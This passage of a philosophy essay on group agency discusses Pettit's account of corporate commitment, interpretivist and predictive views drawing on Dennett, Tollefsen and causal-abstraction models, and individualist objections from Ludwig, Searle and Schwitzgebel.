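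- In a report, Maria keeps both excuses. She speaks about her own wishes as she might speak about someone else's.
- In an avowal, she gives up the excuse of having misread her own mind, but she can still say that she changed it.
- In a promise, which the 2023 paper calls a pledge, she gives up both.

The fewer excuses speakers leave themselves, the more they stand to lose if they don't act as they said, and the more reason others have to believe them. Pettit uses "commitment" here in the game theorists' sense, in which people commit themselves to a statement by staking money on it. He is not yet claiming that the speaker has a moral duty.

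Groups are well placed to avow their attitudes. When a carmaker's authorised spokesperson announces a recall, she makes it the company's plan, because the members have accepted that, in their roles, they will act as her words require. A plant manager who thinks the recall is a waste of money still orders the parts. A journalist who reports that the company plans a recall may have misread the evidence, since the article doesn't determine whether the plan exists. The spokesperson can't later say that the evidence misled her, because she wasn't relying on evidence about the company's mind. In a passage that Townsend quotes, Pettit says that if the group fails to live up to her words, she can only resign, offer some other excuse, or apologise on the group's behalf.

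To make a promise, a group must also be able to keep an intention when it later has reasons to drop it. Pettit thinks the benefits of being trusted can make this possible. A carmaker that promises its dealers free replacement brakes for five years may regret the cost by the third year, but it could lose more by breaking its word. He adds that a group can promise only intentions. Its beliefs are meant to follow evidence it does not control, so a carmaker can promise to test its brakes every year but not to keep believing they are safe.

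A group can make some commitments without words. Where everyone expects companies to respect property and keep contracts, a company that does not object has in effect pledged to do so. Through its statements and its silence, a group presents an image of itself that others can rely on. Following the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, Pettit calls anything that can do this a person. He uses the word to describe how the group functions, and distinguishes this from personhood as a moral status.

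### The five elements of group agency

Pettit's 2023 paper places the capacity for commitment at the end of a list of five elements:

1. Purposive flexibility: the group pursues its goals across varied situations, guided by its representations of them.
2. Individual acquiescence: members go along with the parts that the group's organisation gives them, and accept that others will play theirs.
3. Authorising a voice: members let a voice, such as a single spokesperson's, determine the group's goals and representations.
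4. Constructing a voice: members create that voice through a procedure that draws on their own views but corrects inconsistencies.
5. A capacity for commitment: through its voice, the group can avow its attitudes and pledge its intentions.

Acquiescence has to be intentional, but only in a weak sense. A climber who knows that a mountain is dangerous intentionally puts her health at risk, even though she regrets the risk. In the same way, a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation knowingly helps to sustain the company, even if he resents the work.

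Hobbes thought that a company of merchants could become an agent by following a single spokesperson. Pettit finds this model instructive but grants that it may describe only one powerful individual who gets others to carry out his wishes, much like the sole owner in the first section. Hobbes's alternative was to follow the majority, which can leave the group with contradictory judgments. Pettit therefore wants members to construct a voice. They could take the straw votes described in the previous section, or they could ask a committee to work out which combinations of answers are consistent and then choose one as a group. If the questions are whether P, whether Q, and whether both, there are four such combinations. Requiring every group agent to have a constructed voice seems too strong, though, because the board whose directors line up along a single spectrum of opinion doesn't need one.

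*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, an earlier paper by Townsend, attributes to Pettit the view that a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, and raises a puzzle about it. It is hard to see how the people could take that step unless they were already an agent. Joint action seems to be enough for this. Five friends can each agree to a club's rules, just as the strangers on the beach each joined the human chain, and the club can become an agent once they start to follow the rules.

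### Companies that lie

If an authorised statement gives a group the attitude it expresses, it is hard to see how the group could lie about what it believes. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes such a lie in *Group belief*, on Oxford University Press's blog, using a slightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they openly agree that the company will officially hold that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful. The company then puts this in its advertising and defends it against objections.

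Lackey argues against the view that a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as the group's position. On that view the company is sincere, but we would naturally say it is lying. The case is also a problem for Pettit's claim that a group's voice determines its attitudes, because the directors are certainly authorised to speak for the company.

Pettit's best reply is that the directors speak for Philip Morris inside the company as well as outside it. When they decide to deny the danger because admitting it would be expensive, their decision makes sense only if the company believes the danger is real, and the staff who carry out the decision work on that assumption. Pettit already allows that we must credit a group with beliefs its voice has never stated to make sense of how it acts. But on this reply, the company's belief is the one that guides its conduct, and outsiders who trust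 its advertisements will get that belief wrong. Talking to the company would then be a poor way to find out what it thinks. It would still be a way to hold the company to account, since Philip Morris could not excuse its advertisements by saying it had been mistaken about what it believed.

Townsend objects that Pettit's account of avowal leaves out some of what even a sincere speaker must answer for. If Per tells you that Oslo is south of Bergen, you can challenge him on whether it is true, and he then has to give you geographical reasons. On Pettit's account, Per has committed himself only to having the belief and acting accordingly. By that standard, a tobacco company that sincerely believed cigarettes were harmless would have kept its word, but a smoker could still demand the evidence. Townsend thinks the account may suit companies and political parties because they often speak mainly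 to state their positions, but he concludes that it leaves out something central to ordinary conversation between persons. Pettit could add that groups must also defend what they assert, and many companies can do this because they employ people who know the evidence.

### Agency or a sophisticated form of it

A smuggling ring may deny its own existence and promise outsiders nothing. Its leaders choose the routes and its couriers follow them. When the police close one port, the ring uses another, and it replaces the couriers who go to prison. Detectives can establish all of this from seizures and phone records, without communicating with the ring. The ring is therefore a counterexample to the claim that we can recognise human group agents only by dealing with them as we deal with persons. It does not refute the claim that such agents need a voice, because Pettit can say that the leaders' orders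 are the ring's voice and that couriers can hold the ring to its promises of pay.

The 2023 paper counts ant colonies and beehives as group agents. Both cope with changes in nesting sites, food sources and enemies, although no ant or bee speaks for the rest. Pettit thinks people cannot form an agent in this way, because we regard whatever we do for a group as our own action rather than a reflex, and as one for which others can hold us responsible. So his requirement of a voice is a claim about how people form group agents, and it does not follow from the definition of agency. He also says a group agent might, "strictly speaking", form with only the first four elements, though he thinks the capacity for commitment inevitably comes with them.

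Individual animals are also agents, even though they cannot make promises. In an interview on the podcast Mindscape, Pettit described a chimpanzee that needs a stick from the next cage and reaches towards it, so that its neighbour sees what it wants and usually hands the stick over. The chimpanzee has a goal and can make it known, but it cannot give its word. Pettit also argued in the interview that human mental life is an internalised form of social practices such as conversing and keeping promises. This helps explain why he looks for these practices in groups, but they are signs of humanlike agents in particular.

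People also make demands of groups that have no voice. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, discusses groups with no procedure for making decisions, such as a family whose members all owe someone an apology, or train passengers who could together stop a bully. He argues that others can hold such a group accountable if its members can jointly sympathise, act on that sympathy, and respond to their own conduct with attitudes such as guilt. If he is right, we can reasonably address a demand to several people who do not form a group agent, so Pettit's test has to require a single authorised voice that can bind the members. Even that is not quite enough, since a sole owner can make and keep promises in a firm's name without the firm being an agent.

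Conversability is best understood as a mark of a sophisticated agent, one that can make agreements and answer for them. A company that speaks through its own procedures and keeps its word as staff and circumstances change almost certainly meets List and Pettit's three conditions, because keeping its word requires it to track its situation and adjust its behaviour. A group that cannot make promises to outsiders may also meet them, but an investigator would have to find that out from its conduct.

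## The predictive view: a group is an agent if treating it as one forecasts its behaviour

On the predictive view, a group is an agent if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as one. A detective who cannot question the smuggling ring from the previous section may still predict its next shipment by assuming that the ring wants to move its goods and knows which ports are open. Pettit doubts that we can recognise a human group agent without dealing with it as we deal with persons, but on the predictive view the detective can do so if such predictions are reliable.

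### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Astronomers take the physical stance towards planets when they calculate orbits from masses and laws of motion. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven takes the design stance when they expect it to ring then because it was built to, without knowing anything about its circuits. When we take the intentional stance, we assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett's criterion for an agent, which List quotes, is that it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

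The word "usefully" keeps the criterion from covering everything. Dennett considered a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This theory predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that, so the beliefs and desires add nothing. The detective, however, can't predict where the next shipment will turn up without guessing what the ring wants.

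### Tollefsen on organisations

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies Dennett's idea to organisations. One of her examples is the Ford Motor Company's response to a rise in petrol prices. If we assume that Ford wants to make a profit and believes that buyers will now avoid large vehicles, we can predict that it will discount those vehicles. Strohmaier (2019) notes in *Two theories of group agency* that Tollefsen thinks we can make this prediction while ignoring what individual managers do.

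Her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations*, defends the view that something is an intentional agent if and only if it is interpretable. Strohmaier calls this interpretivism and explains it using an ideal interpreter, who knows everything the group does and can process all of it. The group has a belief or desire if and only if this interpreter would successfully predict the group's behaviour by ascribing it. The interpreter has to be ideal because ordinary observers miss things. For example, Ford still has its goals even if a journalist misreads them.

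Tollefsen adds that an agent deliberates from a "rational point of view", which is also a locus of authority and responsibility, and she argues that organisations have such a point of view. For example, a Ford manager deciding what to do about unsold trucks might reason from Ford's finances and commitments, even if she would personally prefer to stop making trucks. This requires more of an agent than predictability, and it brings Tollefsen closer to Pettit than the slogan about interpretation suggests.

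Interpretivism is attractive partly because it explains how very different organisations can share a belief. In *Collective Intentionality*, an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Tollefsen imagines that General Motors and the Federal Reserve both believe that interest rates should fall. If a group's belief is a particular arrangement of its members' attitudes, this shared belief is hard to explain, because the two organisations may form their views in different ways. An interpretivist can say that they share the belief because ascribing it makes sense of what each does, as when the Federal Reserve votes for a cut and General Motors lobbies for one.

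Tollefsen also argues against treating such ascriptions as useful fictions. She grants that false theories sometimes predict well, but takes predictive success as initial evidence that the ascriptions are not simply false. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she uses similar reasoning to defend group-level explanations and urges social scientists to accept them.

A sceptic can reply that we were predicting Ford's executives all along. Anyone who already knows their plans learns nothing more from hearing what Ford wants, just as we learn nothing from saying that the lectern wants to stay put. The best answer is that few of us know who Ford's executives are, and that the prediction would hold even if the board replaced them all. So talk of Ford's goals is useful to people who know little about its members, but it may not be useful to Strohmaier's ideal interpreter,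 who might predict just as well from the executives' behaviour.

### Evidence of agency, or agency itself

List accepts that interpretability is good evidence of agency but holds that agency itself consists in meeting the three conditions. Similarly, a fever is good evidence of an infection, but a patient can have either without the other. In the first section's cases, the robot that a technician steers by radio and the machine that runs on a lookup table are both predictable from the intentional stance. List can say that this evidence is misleading, whereas a strict interpretivist has to accept the lookup table as an agent and explain why the steered robot is not one too.

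List has not always put the point this way. Strohmaier quotes a passage from List and Pettit's 2011 book arguing that a system's performance should determine which attitudes we ascribe to it, and that its make-up is at most indirect evidence. He therefore classes both of them as interpretivists, along with Tollefsen.

Strohmaier prefers functionalism, the view that a group has a belief if and only if it has a state that plays the causal role of a belief. Functionalists can look inside the group for that state, but interpretivists must rely on outward behaviour. In a person, the skull roughly separates inner workings from outward behaviour. Groups have no comparable physical boundary, so Strohmaier proposes that what a member does counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. A department's library team shows outward behaviour when it puts books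 back on the shelves, but not when its members discuss among themselves where the books should go. Without such a boundary, interpretivists could use every meeting and memo as evidence, and their view would hardly differ from functionalism.

He argues that interpretivism fails for distinct groups that always share all their members. In Margaret Gilbert's example, a company's dress-code committee and its telephone committee happen to consist of the same people. Suppose these people order headsets for the office. They know which committee decided on the purchase because they took part in the decision, but an observer who sees only the order may be unable to tell. An interpretivist could reply that the committees would act differently in other circumstances. If the company abolished the telephone committee, for instance, the orders for headsets would stop. That seems right, but it means we need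 to know what a group would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to another policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

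They explain the test with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares in a row. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

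and if it steps left the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start stepping left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that it usually slips the wrong way.

The experimenter changes a lasting condition, such as where the cheese usually is, and watches whether the mouse's policy changes in response. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, would reveal nothing about its policy. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, enough of these experiments identify which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

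The same method can separate a firm's goals from its means. Suppose a firm reacts to everything that affects its market share. It may want market share for its own sake, or only because a larger share brings more profit. If profit no longer depended on market share, a firm that wanted only profit would stop reacting. Nobody can run this experiment cleanly on a real company, but a change in the law or the collapse of a market sometimes comes close.

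Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room. Some organisations may be similar. An office that applies an outdated statute to the letter, whatever the consequences, does not adapt, but the office and the legislature together might.

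The procedure is difficult to apply to groups when several agents have the same goal. Kenton and colleagues consider a person and a robot assistant that both serve the person's preferences. Their procedure assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they treat as an error and hope to correct. But whether two agents with one goal should count as one is the very question a theory of group agency has to answer.

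### Matching a model of the group to a model of its members

Jørgensen and colleagues address that question with two causal models of the same people. For example, if twelve partners own a bakery and vote on its bread price, the detailed model contains each partner's preferences and vote, the voting rule and the resulting price. The simpler model contains a single agent, the bakery, which has its own preferences and chooses the price.

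A kind of dictionary connects the two models. It translates what happens among the partners into what happens to the bakery, and it also translates changes. If four partners come to want dearer bread, for example, the dictionary says how far the bakery's preferences have shifted. The simple model is a valid summary if it makes no difference whether we translate before or after working out the effects. We can change the partners' preferences, let them vote, and translate the result. Or we can translate the change first and let the bakery choose. In symbols, for every change y that the dictionary covers,

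τ(members' model after y) = group model after ω(y),

where τ translates outcomes and ω translates changes. If chance plays a part, the two sides must give every outcome the same probability. The models must also agree when nobody changes anything. Philosophers and computer scientists call this relation causal abstraction.

Matching the group's present behaviour would not be enough. Suppose the price of bread equals the average of what the twelve partners want, but only because the founder sets it and her tastes are average. A model in which the bakery follows the partners' average preference fits today's price perfectly, but it fails as soon as the other eleven change their minds and the price stays the same.

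The bakery in the simpler model also has to be rational, which Jørgensen and colleagues mainly judge by a standard called best response. A choice is a best response if no other choice would give the agent higher expected utility while everything else, including what others do, stays the same. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome.

By this standard, people who share a goal do not automatically form a single agent. Suppose two departments must each choose between old and new software. If both choose the new system, the result is worth 2 to each of them. If both keep the old one, it is worth 1, and if they choose differently, it is worth 0. When both use the old system, neither gains by switching alone, but a single agent choosing for both would pick the new one. The detailed model of two departments therefore has two stable outcomes and the simple model of one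 agent has only one, so the models do not match. Jørgensen and colleagues, who use these payoffs, show that the models do match if each department chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick the new system, as one agent would. So whether the departments form a single agent depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

Without a further condition, this approach would count even a rock as an agent. If an agent assigns the same utility to every outcome, whatever it does is a best response, so a rock modelled as indifferent to everything is perfectly rational. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this model makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts, which excludes the rock.

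This condition rules out things that never respond, but it still allows constant utility functions. A traffic jam grows when more drivers take the road, so its behaviour differs between contexts, yet we could describe it as an agent to which every outcome is equally good. To learn anything from calling a group an agent, we need to ascribe to it a utility function under which some of its possible actions would be mistakes.

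Even with that addition, the approach is more permissive than Pettit's. He denies that a market is an agent, because the private aims of buyers and sellers already explain what it does. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets among the groups to which we might intuitively ascribe collective agency, and in their framework an explanation in terms of members does not compete with one in terms of the group. The detailed model of the bakery always explains the price, whether or not the simple one also works. (They also apply the framework to a two-part learning program and prove a theorem about components that never adapt, which bear on the later discussion of tools.)

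### Five countries vote on pollution

To illustrate the framework, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. The smallest country had 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each country used a voting mechanism to decide how much to pollute, and each citizen had the utility function

u = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world's total. The number a measures how much the citizen gains from national pollution, perhaps through cheaper energy, while b measures how quickly that gain tails off and d how much the world's pollution hurts. These three numbers differed from citizen to citizen. The researchers then intervened on preferences by lowering a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

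In the group model, each country is a single agent whose utility function has the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. A little calculus gives its best response:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

The ratio D/B determines how strongly a country's pollution falls as the world's total rises. For two of the three mechanisms, the researchers estimated this ratio by changing preferences only in the other countries and observing how the country responded. They assumed that changing the preferences of a country's own citizens affects only A/B. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to estimate each country's A/B from changes in citizens' preferences, and tested the resulting predictions on 500 new interventions.

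The baseline for comparison always predicts the pollution level from before any intervention. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

| Voting mechanism | Group model | Baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

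Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their a, b and d, and the country chooses the pollution level that maximises their total utility. Payments give everyone an incentive to report honestly. Adding up the citizens' utility functions gives a function of the same form, so the group model is correct by construction. The small remaining error comes from the network learning the translation imperfectly, and the 95.0% is more a check on the method than a finding about voting.

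Median voting is more informative because nothing guarantees that the group model will fit. Each citizen has a preferred level of pollution, given what other countries do, and the country adopts the median. The model fits well anyway because each citizen's preferred level follows a formula like the country's, so the country behaves much like its median citizen. It resembles the board from an earlier section whose directors' opinions fall along a single spectrum. On the predictive view, the model can describe both a median voter and a national agent, though a sceptic could say it describes only the voter.

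Under the random dictator mechanism, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, and that citizen's preferences alone decide the country's policy. Each country is therefore fully unified within a draw, but the next draw may pick someone with quite different preferences, so the country has no preferences that last from one draw to the next. The group model has to make its prediction without knowing who will be picked, and it did badly even though the researchers supplied it with D/B from the citizens' average.

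This suggests a problem for the predictive view. If one citizen had ruled each country throughout, the group model should have predicted very well, because a dictator's utility function has exactly the form the model assumes. Yet such a country is like the firm whose sole owner uses it as an instrument. We can infer from a good forecast that something in the country pursues a stable goal, but not whether it is the country or its ruler.

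For real states, the simulation shows only that such modelling can work. Its citizens care about one issue, and the researchers gave citizens and countries preferences of the same convenient mathematical form. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism. The baseline is easy to beat because it predicts no change in a test where preferences always change. A network that predicted pollution levels directly from citizens' preferences, without modelling goals, might have done as well, but they report no such comparison. A model with goals should be most useful for questions unlike those in its training data, such as how one country would react if another adopted an entirely new policy. A stronger test would compare the two kinds of model on such questions.

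### Whether agency depends on the observer's choice of model

Someone has to decide who belongs to the group, which quantities to include in the model and what to count as a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable, so we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on an arbitrary choice.

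An example about boundaries comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick may count as one system with the stick or as a separate system that uses it. Similarly, a carmaker's dealers and temporary staff may count as part of the company or as separate from it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in the model. Goals are harder still, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted 20 degrees, and we need some further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless. An office that follows a rulebook could be called adaptive because it treats different cases differently, or fixed because it treats the same case the same way every time.

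Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that their view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. If that were right, a company could rebut the claim that it had wanted something by recommending a different model of itself.

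But a fact can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Once we have fixed the members, the group and the dictionary between them, whether the two models match is also a matter of fact. Jørgensen and colleagues could not have made the random dictator countries predictable by looking at them differently.

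Even if agency depends on the frame, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary, because some frames are plainly worse than others. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a goal depends on which variables a model includes. If an economist leaves profit out of a model of a firm, sales may look like the firm's goal. A second economist who adds profit may find that the firm stops pursuing sales whenever they become unprofitable. The second economist has learned something the first missed, so it would be odd to say that they merely have different perspectives. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, but suggest that we could use Dennett's idea and prefer the frame that predicts or explains the most.

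That rule may still leave ties, because a model of the carmaker that includes its dealers might forecast prices exactly as well as one that leaves them out. This hardly matters to an economist, who can say without contradiction that the company and the wider network are both agents, just as a company and one of its divisions might both be. It matters more to a court that has to decide whether the carmaker knew about faulty brakes when only a dealer had heard the complaints. The court could not settle that question by forecasting prices better.

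## The individualist view: only the members think and act

Individualists would tell the court to find out which people heard the complaints about the brakes and what their jobs required them to do next. They think there is no further fact about what the carmaker knew. Fourie cites the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who argued that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Lewis was writing shortly after the Second World War, when commentators were debating the guilt of the German people. He thought talk of a collective agent was at most shorthand for many individual acts.

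On the individualist view, statements about what a company does are shorthand for statements about what individuals do. But it isn't obvious which individual acts we describe when we say that a company has merged, issued shares or stayed bound by a contract after everyone who negotiated it has left. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has worked out the most detailed answer.

### How a company signs a contract

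Ludwig starts with small groups. "We lifted the bench" can mean that each of us lifted it in turn, or that we lifted it together. If x stands for any one of us and e for an event, the two readings are:

- separately: for every x there is an e such that x is an agent of e, and e is a lifting of the bench;
- together: there is an e such that every x is an agent of e, nobody else is, and e is a lifting of the bench.

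The two readings differ mainly in whether there are several liftings or one, and neither mentions a group that lifts anything. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that we can always paraphrase sentences about groups in this way and offers three counterexamples. Ludwig (2017) replies to them in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*.

"The company signed the contract" is harder to explain, because most people in the company took no part in the signing. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) explains such sentences through proxies, people whose actions count as someone else's doing something. Suppose that Dana, the carmaker's head of purchasing, signs a contract for brake pads with a supplier. She alone is the direct agent of the signature. An individualist has to explain why her signature commits the carmaker, when the same signature by a visitor would commit only the visitor.

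It does so because Dana has what Ludwig calls a status role. A twenty-dollar bill can work as money, and a piece of wood as a chess king, only because the people who use them accept them as such. A status role is a function of this kind that people give to a person, who accepts it and fulfils it through her own intentional actions. Both sides have to accept the arrangement. People at the carmaker treat the head of purchasing's signature as settling what they will pay for, and the supplier recognises that Dana is signing in that role.

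Dana's authority comes through a chain. Shareholders elect a board, which appoints a chief executive, who appoints Dana. Ludwig argues that the members who authorise such a chain are themselves agents of its result, partly in the way that people who form a ring around a house are each agents of surrounding it. Each person's place in the ring is part of what it is to surround the house. In the same way, the members' acceptance of Dana's role is part of what makes her signature the company's.

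The full translation is roughly that Dana signed a document in a certain role, that the carmaker's members and the supplier accept that whoever holds this role can commit the carmaker, and that the members, by accepting the role, helped make her signature a commitment. "Signed" therefore means something different when we apply it to the company than when we apply it to Dana. English often uses the same word for both, but sometimes it has two. When a lawyer with a power of attorney signs the papers for a house sale, we say that the lawyer signed the papers and the owner sold the house.

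The translation also makes clear who intended what. If you let a broker invest your savings as she thinks best, you buy whatever shares she buys, but you don't intentionally buy those particular shares. Likewise, the carmaker's members may share an intention that somebody buy parts, while only Dana and a few colleagues intend to buy these brake pads from this supplier. Ludwig can thus explain, without positing a corporate mind, how a company can do something that nearly all its members neither intend nor know about.

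A shareholder who bought in last year had no part in appointing Dana. Ludwig replies that people who join an organisation accept its existing structure, much as they can accept a contract without reading the small print. This works well enough for an employee, but it is strained for someone whose pension fund holds the shares and who has never heard of the carmaker. Ludwig leaves members who join under coercion or false pretences to his longer works. His second answer doesn't need every member to be an agent. Even if the late joiners contribute nothing, the people who create and maintain the roles are all individuals, and no step in the process requires a group-level agent.

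That seems right for signing, hiring, announcing and declaring war, which people can do for a group because they have agreed on what will count as doing it. It is harder to apply to beliefs. A carmaker can proceed on the assumption that its brakes are faulty without anyone signing anything, and as the case of Philip Morris showed, a company's proxies may announce the opposite of the assumption it works on. Ludwig's *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) extends the theory of status roles into a deflationary account of talk about corporate beliefs. An individualist can say that the carmaker's "belief" is a matter of what people in certain roles have written down and what others accept as a basis for their work. A defender of group agents may answer that this accurately describes what a group's belief consists in.

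### As-if minds

Individualists who follow the philosopher John Searle have a reason to reject that answer. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle contrasts a thirsty person with a lawn that is "thirsty" because nobody has watered it. The person has a real desire, which Searle calls intrinsic, while the lawn only behaves as if it had one. His third case is a French sentence about thirst, whose meaning is real but derived from the people who use it. Searle argues that if we took as-if desires for real ones, we would have to credit everything with a mind, including water that "tries" to reach the bottom of a hill.

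Manuel Velasquez applies this to companies. According to Fourie, he holds that we ascribe as-if intentions to a company in two ways. We may describe it by analogy with a person, as we do with the lawn, or prescribe how to treat it, as when a company is to be treated under the law as though it had ordinary intentions.

Searle argues that belief is tied to consciousness. A person who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although the two are the same stuff. So a desire presents its object in one way rather than another. Searle thinks that only the person's conscious point of view settles which way, rather than any facts about behaviour or brain cells. He accepts that people have beliefs while they are asleep or thinking about something else, because those beliefs could become conscious. A company's beliefs could not become conscious unless the company has a consciousness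 of its own.

The argument is weaker for organisations than it looks. Suppose a bank's files list one debtor under two names, and the bank refuses credit under the first name but lends under the second. Its records present the debtor in one way and not another, as its lending shows. Searle could say that the names in the files get their meaning from the clerks who read them. That is true, but the record then has derived meaning, like the French sentence and unlike the thirsty lawn.

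Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance the previous section described, rejects Searle's division altogether, and Dennett's (1993) *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* calls Searle's view of consciousness highly idiosyncratic. List doesn't need to go that far, because he defines beliefs and goals by what they do, so he can grant that companies feel nothing and still call them agents. If Searle's followers want to keep the word "belief" for creatures that could be conscious, List can use another word for the state that leads a carmaker to recall its cars, and his explanation of the recall will be no worse. But he can't assume that this state comes with what we normally associate with belief, such as someone who cares whether the brakes work.

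### The United States as a conscious being

A more surprising reply to Searle is that some groups may meet his condition. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who think that minds are wholly material. Most materialists believe that rabbits are conscious, so they don't think consciousness requires human intelligence. Most would also accept that aliens with very different insides could be conscious if they behaved much as we do, since it would be chauvinistic to insist on neurons.

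Schwitzgebel then imagines two stranger alien species. The first resembles squid whose brains extend through their limbs, and they can detach the limbs and send them off while light signals keep the parts of the brain in contact. So a conscious being need not be in one piece. The second looks like woolly mammoths, but their heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons, and the insects' interactions produce intelligent behaviour. So a conscious being can have animals as its parts. A materialist who accepts both cases has trouble denying that the United States is conscious because it is spread out and has people as parts.

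The country also does many of the things that lead materialists to call a creature conscious. In a 2012 post announcing a draft of the paper, Schwitzgebel lists internal states that represent and respond to its surroundings, and complex linguistic behaviour that includes reporting on and criticising itself. A census would be one example of such self-monitoring. No outside user assigns these states their content, as a programmer might with a simple machine.

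Schwitzgebel leaves readers free to accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a principle that lets them keep materialism without accepting the conclusion, or become more sceptical about this style of metaphysics. François Kammerer looked for such a principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). He proposed, roughly, that a group is not conscious if its organisation depends on how its members think about the group. Americans vote and pay taxes with the United States in mind, whereas the insects don't know that they are controlling a mammoth.

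Schwitzgebel raises three concerns about Kammerer's principle in his 2016 reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*: it may not exclude all actual groups, it seems designed only to avoid the conclusion, and it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members. The last is the most serious. If Americans kept doing exactly what they do now but lost every thought of their country, the principle would no longer rule out the country's being conscious, even though its behaviour had not changed.

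Searle can reject the argument at an earlier step. He takes consciousness to be a biological phenomenon, like digestion, so he can deny that a head full of insects would produce it merely because the mammoth behaves intelligently. This exposes him to the charge of chauvinism, and a materialist who wants to avoid that charge can't use consciousness as a quick way to dismiss group agents. But the argument depends on the size and complexity of the United States, and it gives little reason to think that a bakery with twelve partners is conscious. List's reply is more useful because it covers the bakery as well.

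### Who notices the contradiction

Individualists also object that when a group corrects itself, which is supposed to show that it has a mind, its members do the correcting. Majority votes on connected questions can conflict, so a group has to repair its contradictions to be rational. Suppose the three workers accept all three premises for giving up the pay rise and then reject giving it up. One of them looks at the tally and says "we can't have all four", and the three discuss which vote to change, so every thought in the process belongs to a worker.

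Pettit can point out that the workers reason in an unusual way. Worker 1 thinks the guard is useless, yet she argues from the premise that it is effective, because the group has accepted this. She is working out what the group should think, not what she thinks. This doesn't prove that there is a further thinker, since a novelist can also work out what a fictional character would do on false information.

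The comparison with a brain is also less helpful here than List and Pettit would like. When a person spots a contradiction in her own beliefs, no single neuron understands it, but when a company spots one, some employee usually does. In a passage Spiegel quotes, List and Pettit grant that we use the same mental vocabulary for groups and their members but not for neurons. They deny that this undermines the similarity. It does to some extent, because we can explain how the company fixes the contradiction with beliefs and intentions that we already ascribe to people.

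List and Pettit claim that a group has attitudes that its members maintain and act on, not that it reasons without them. An attitude can exist no matter who maintains it. A person who relies on a friend to point out her contradictions still holds the beliefs herself. The objection that members do the correcting therefore removes one piece of evidence for group minds, namely that groups correct themselves, but leaves open whether groups have attitudes.

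### Hunting together

Individualists deny that there are group agents, so they need another account of how people come to act as one. Spiegel takes one from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares human infants with chimpanzees and argues that cooperation evolved in two steps.

The first came with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago. A change in their environment meant early humans had to hunt together or starve, and they became able to form a joint goal with a partner, such as catching a particular antelope. Each partner knew both roles, and they learned from repeated hunts what anyone in a given role ought to do. Chimpanzees also work in groups to surround monkeys, but after a catch each tries to grab the whole animal, and the dominant one usually gets the most. Tomasello therefore thinks that each was hunting for itself.

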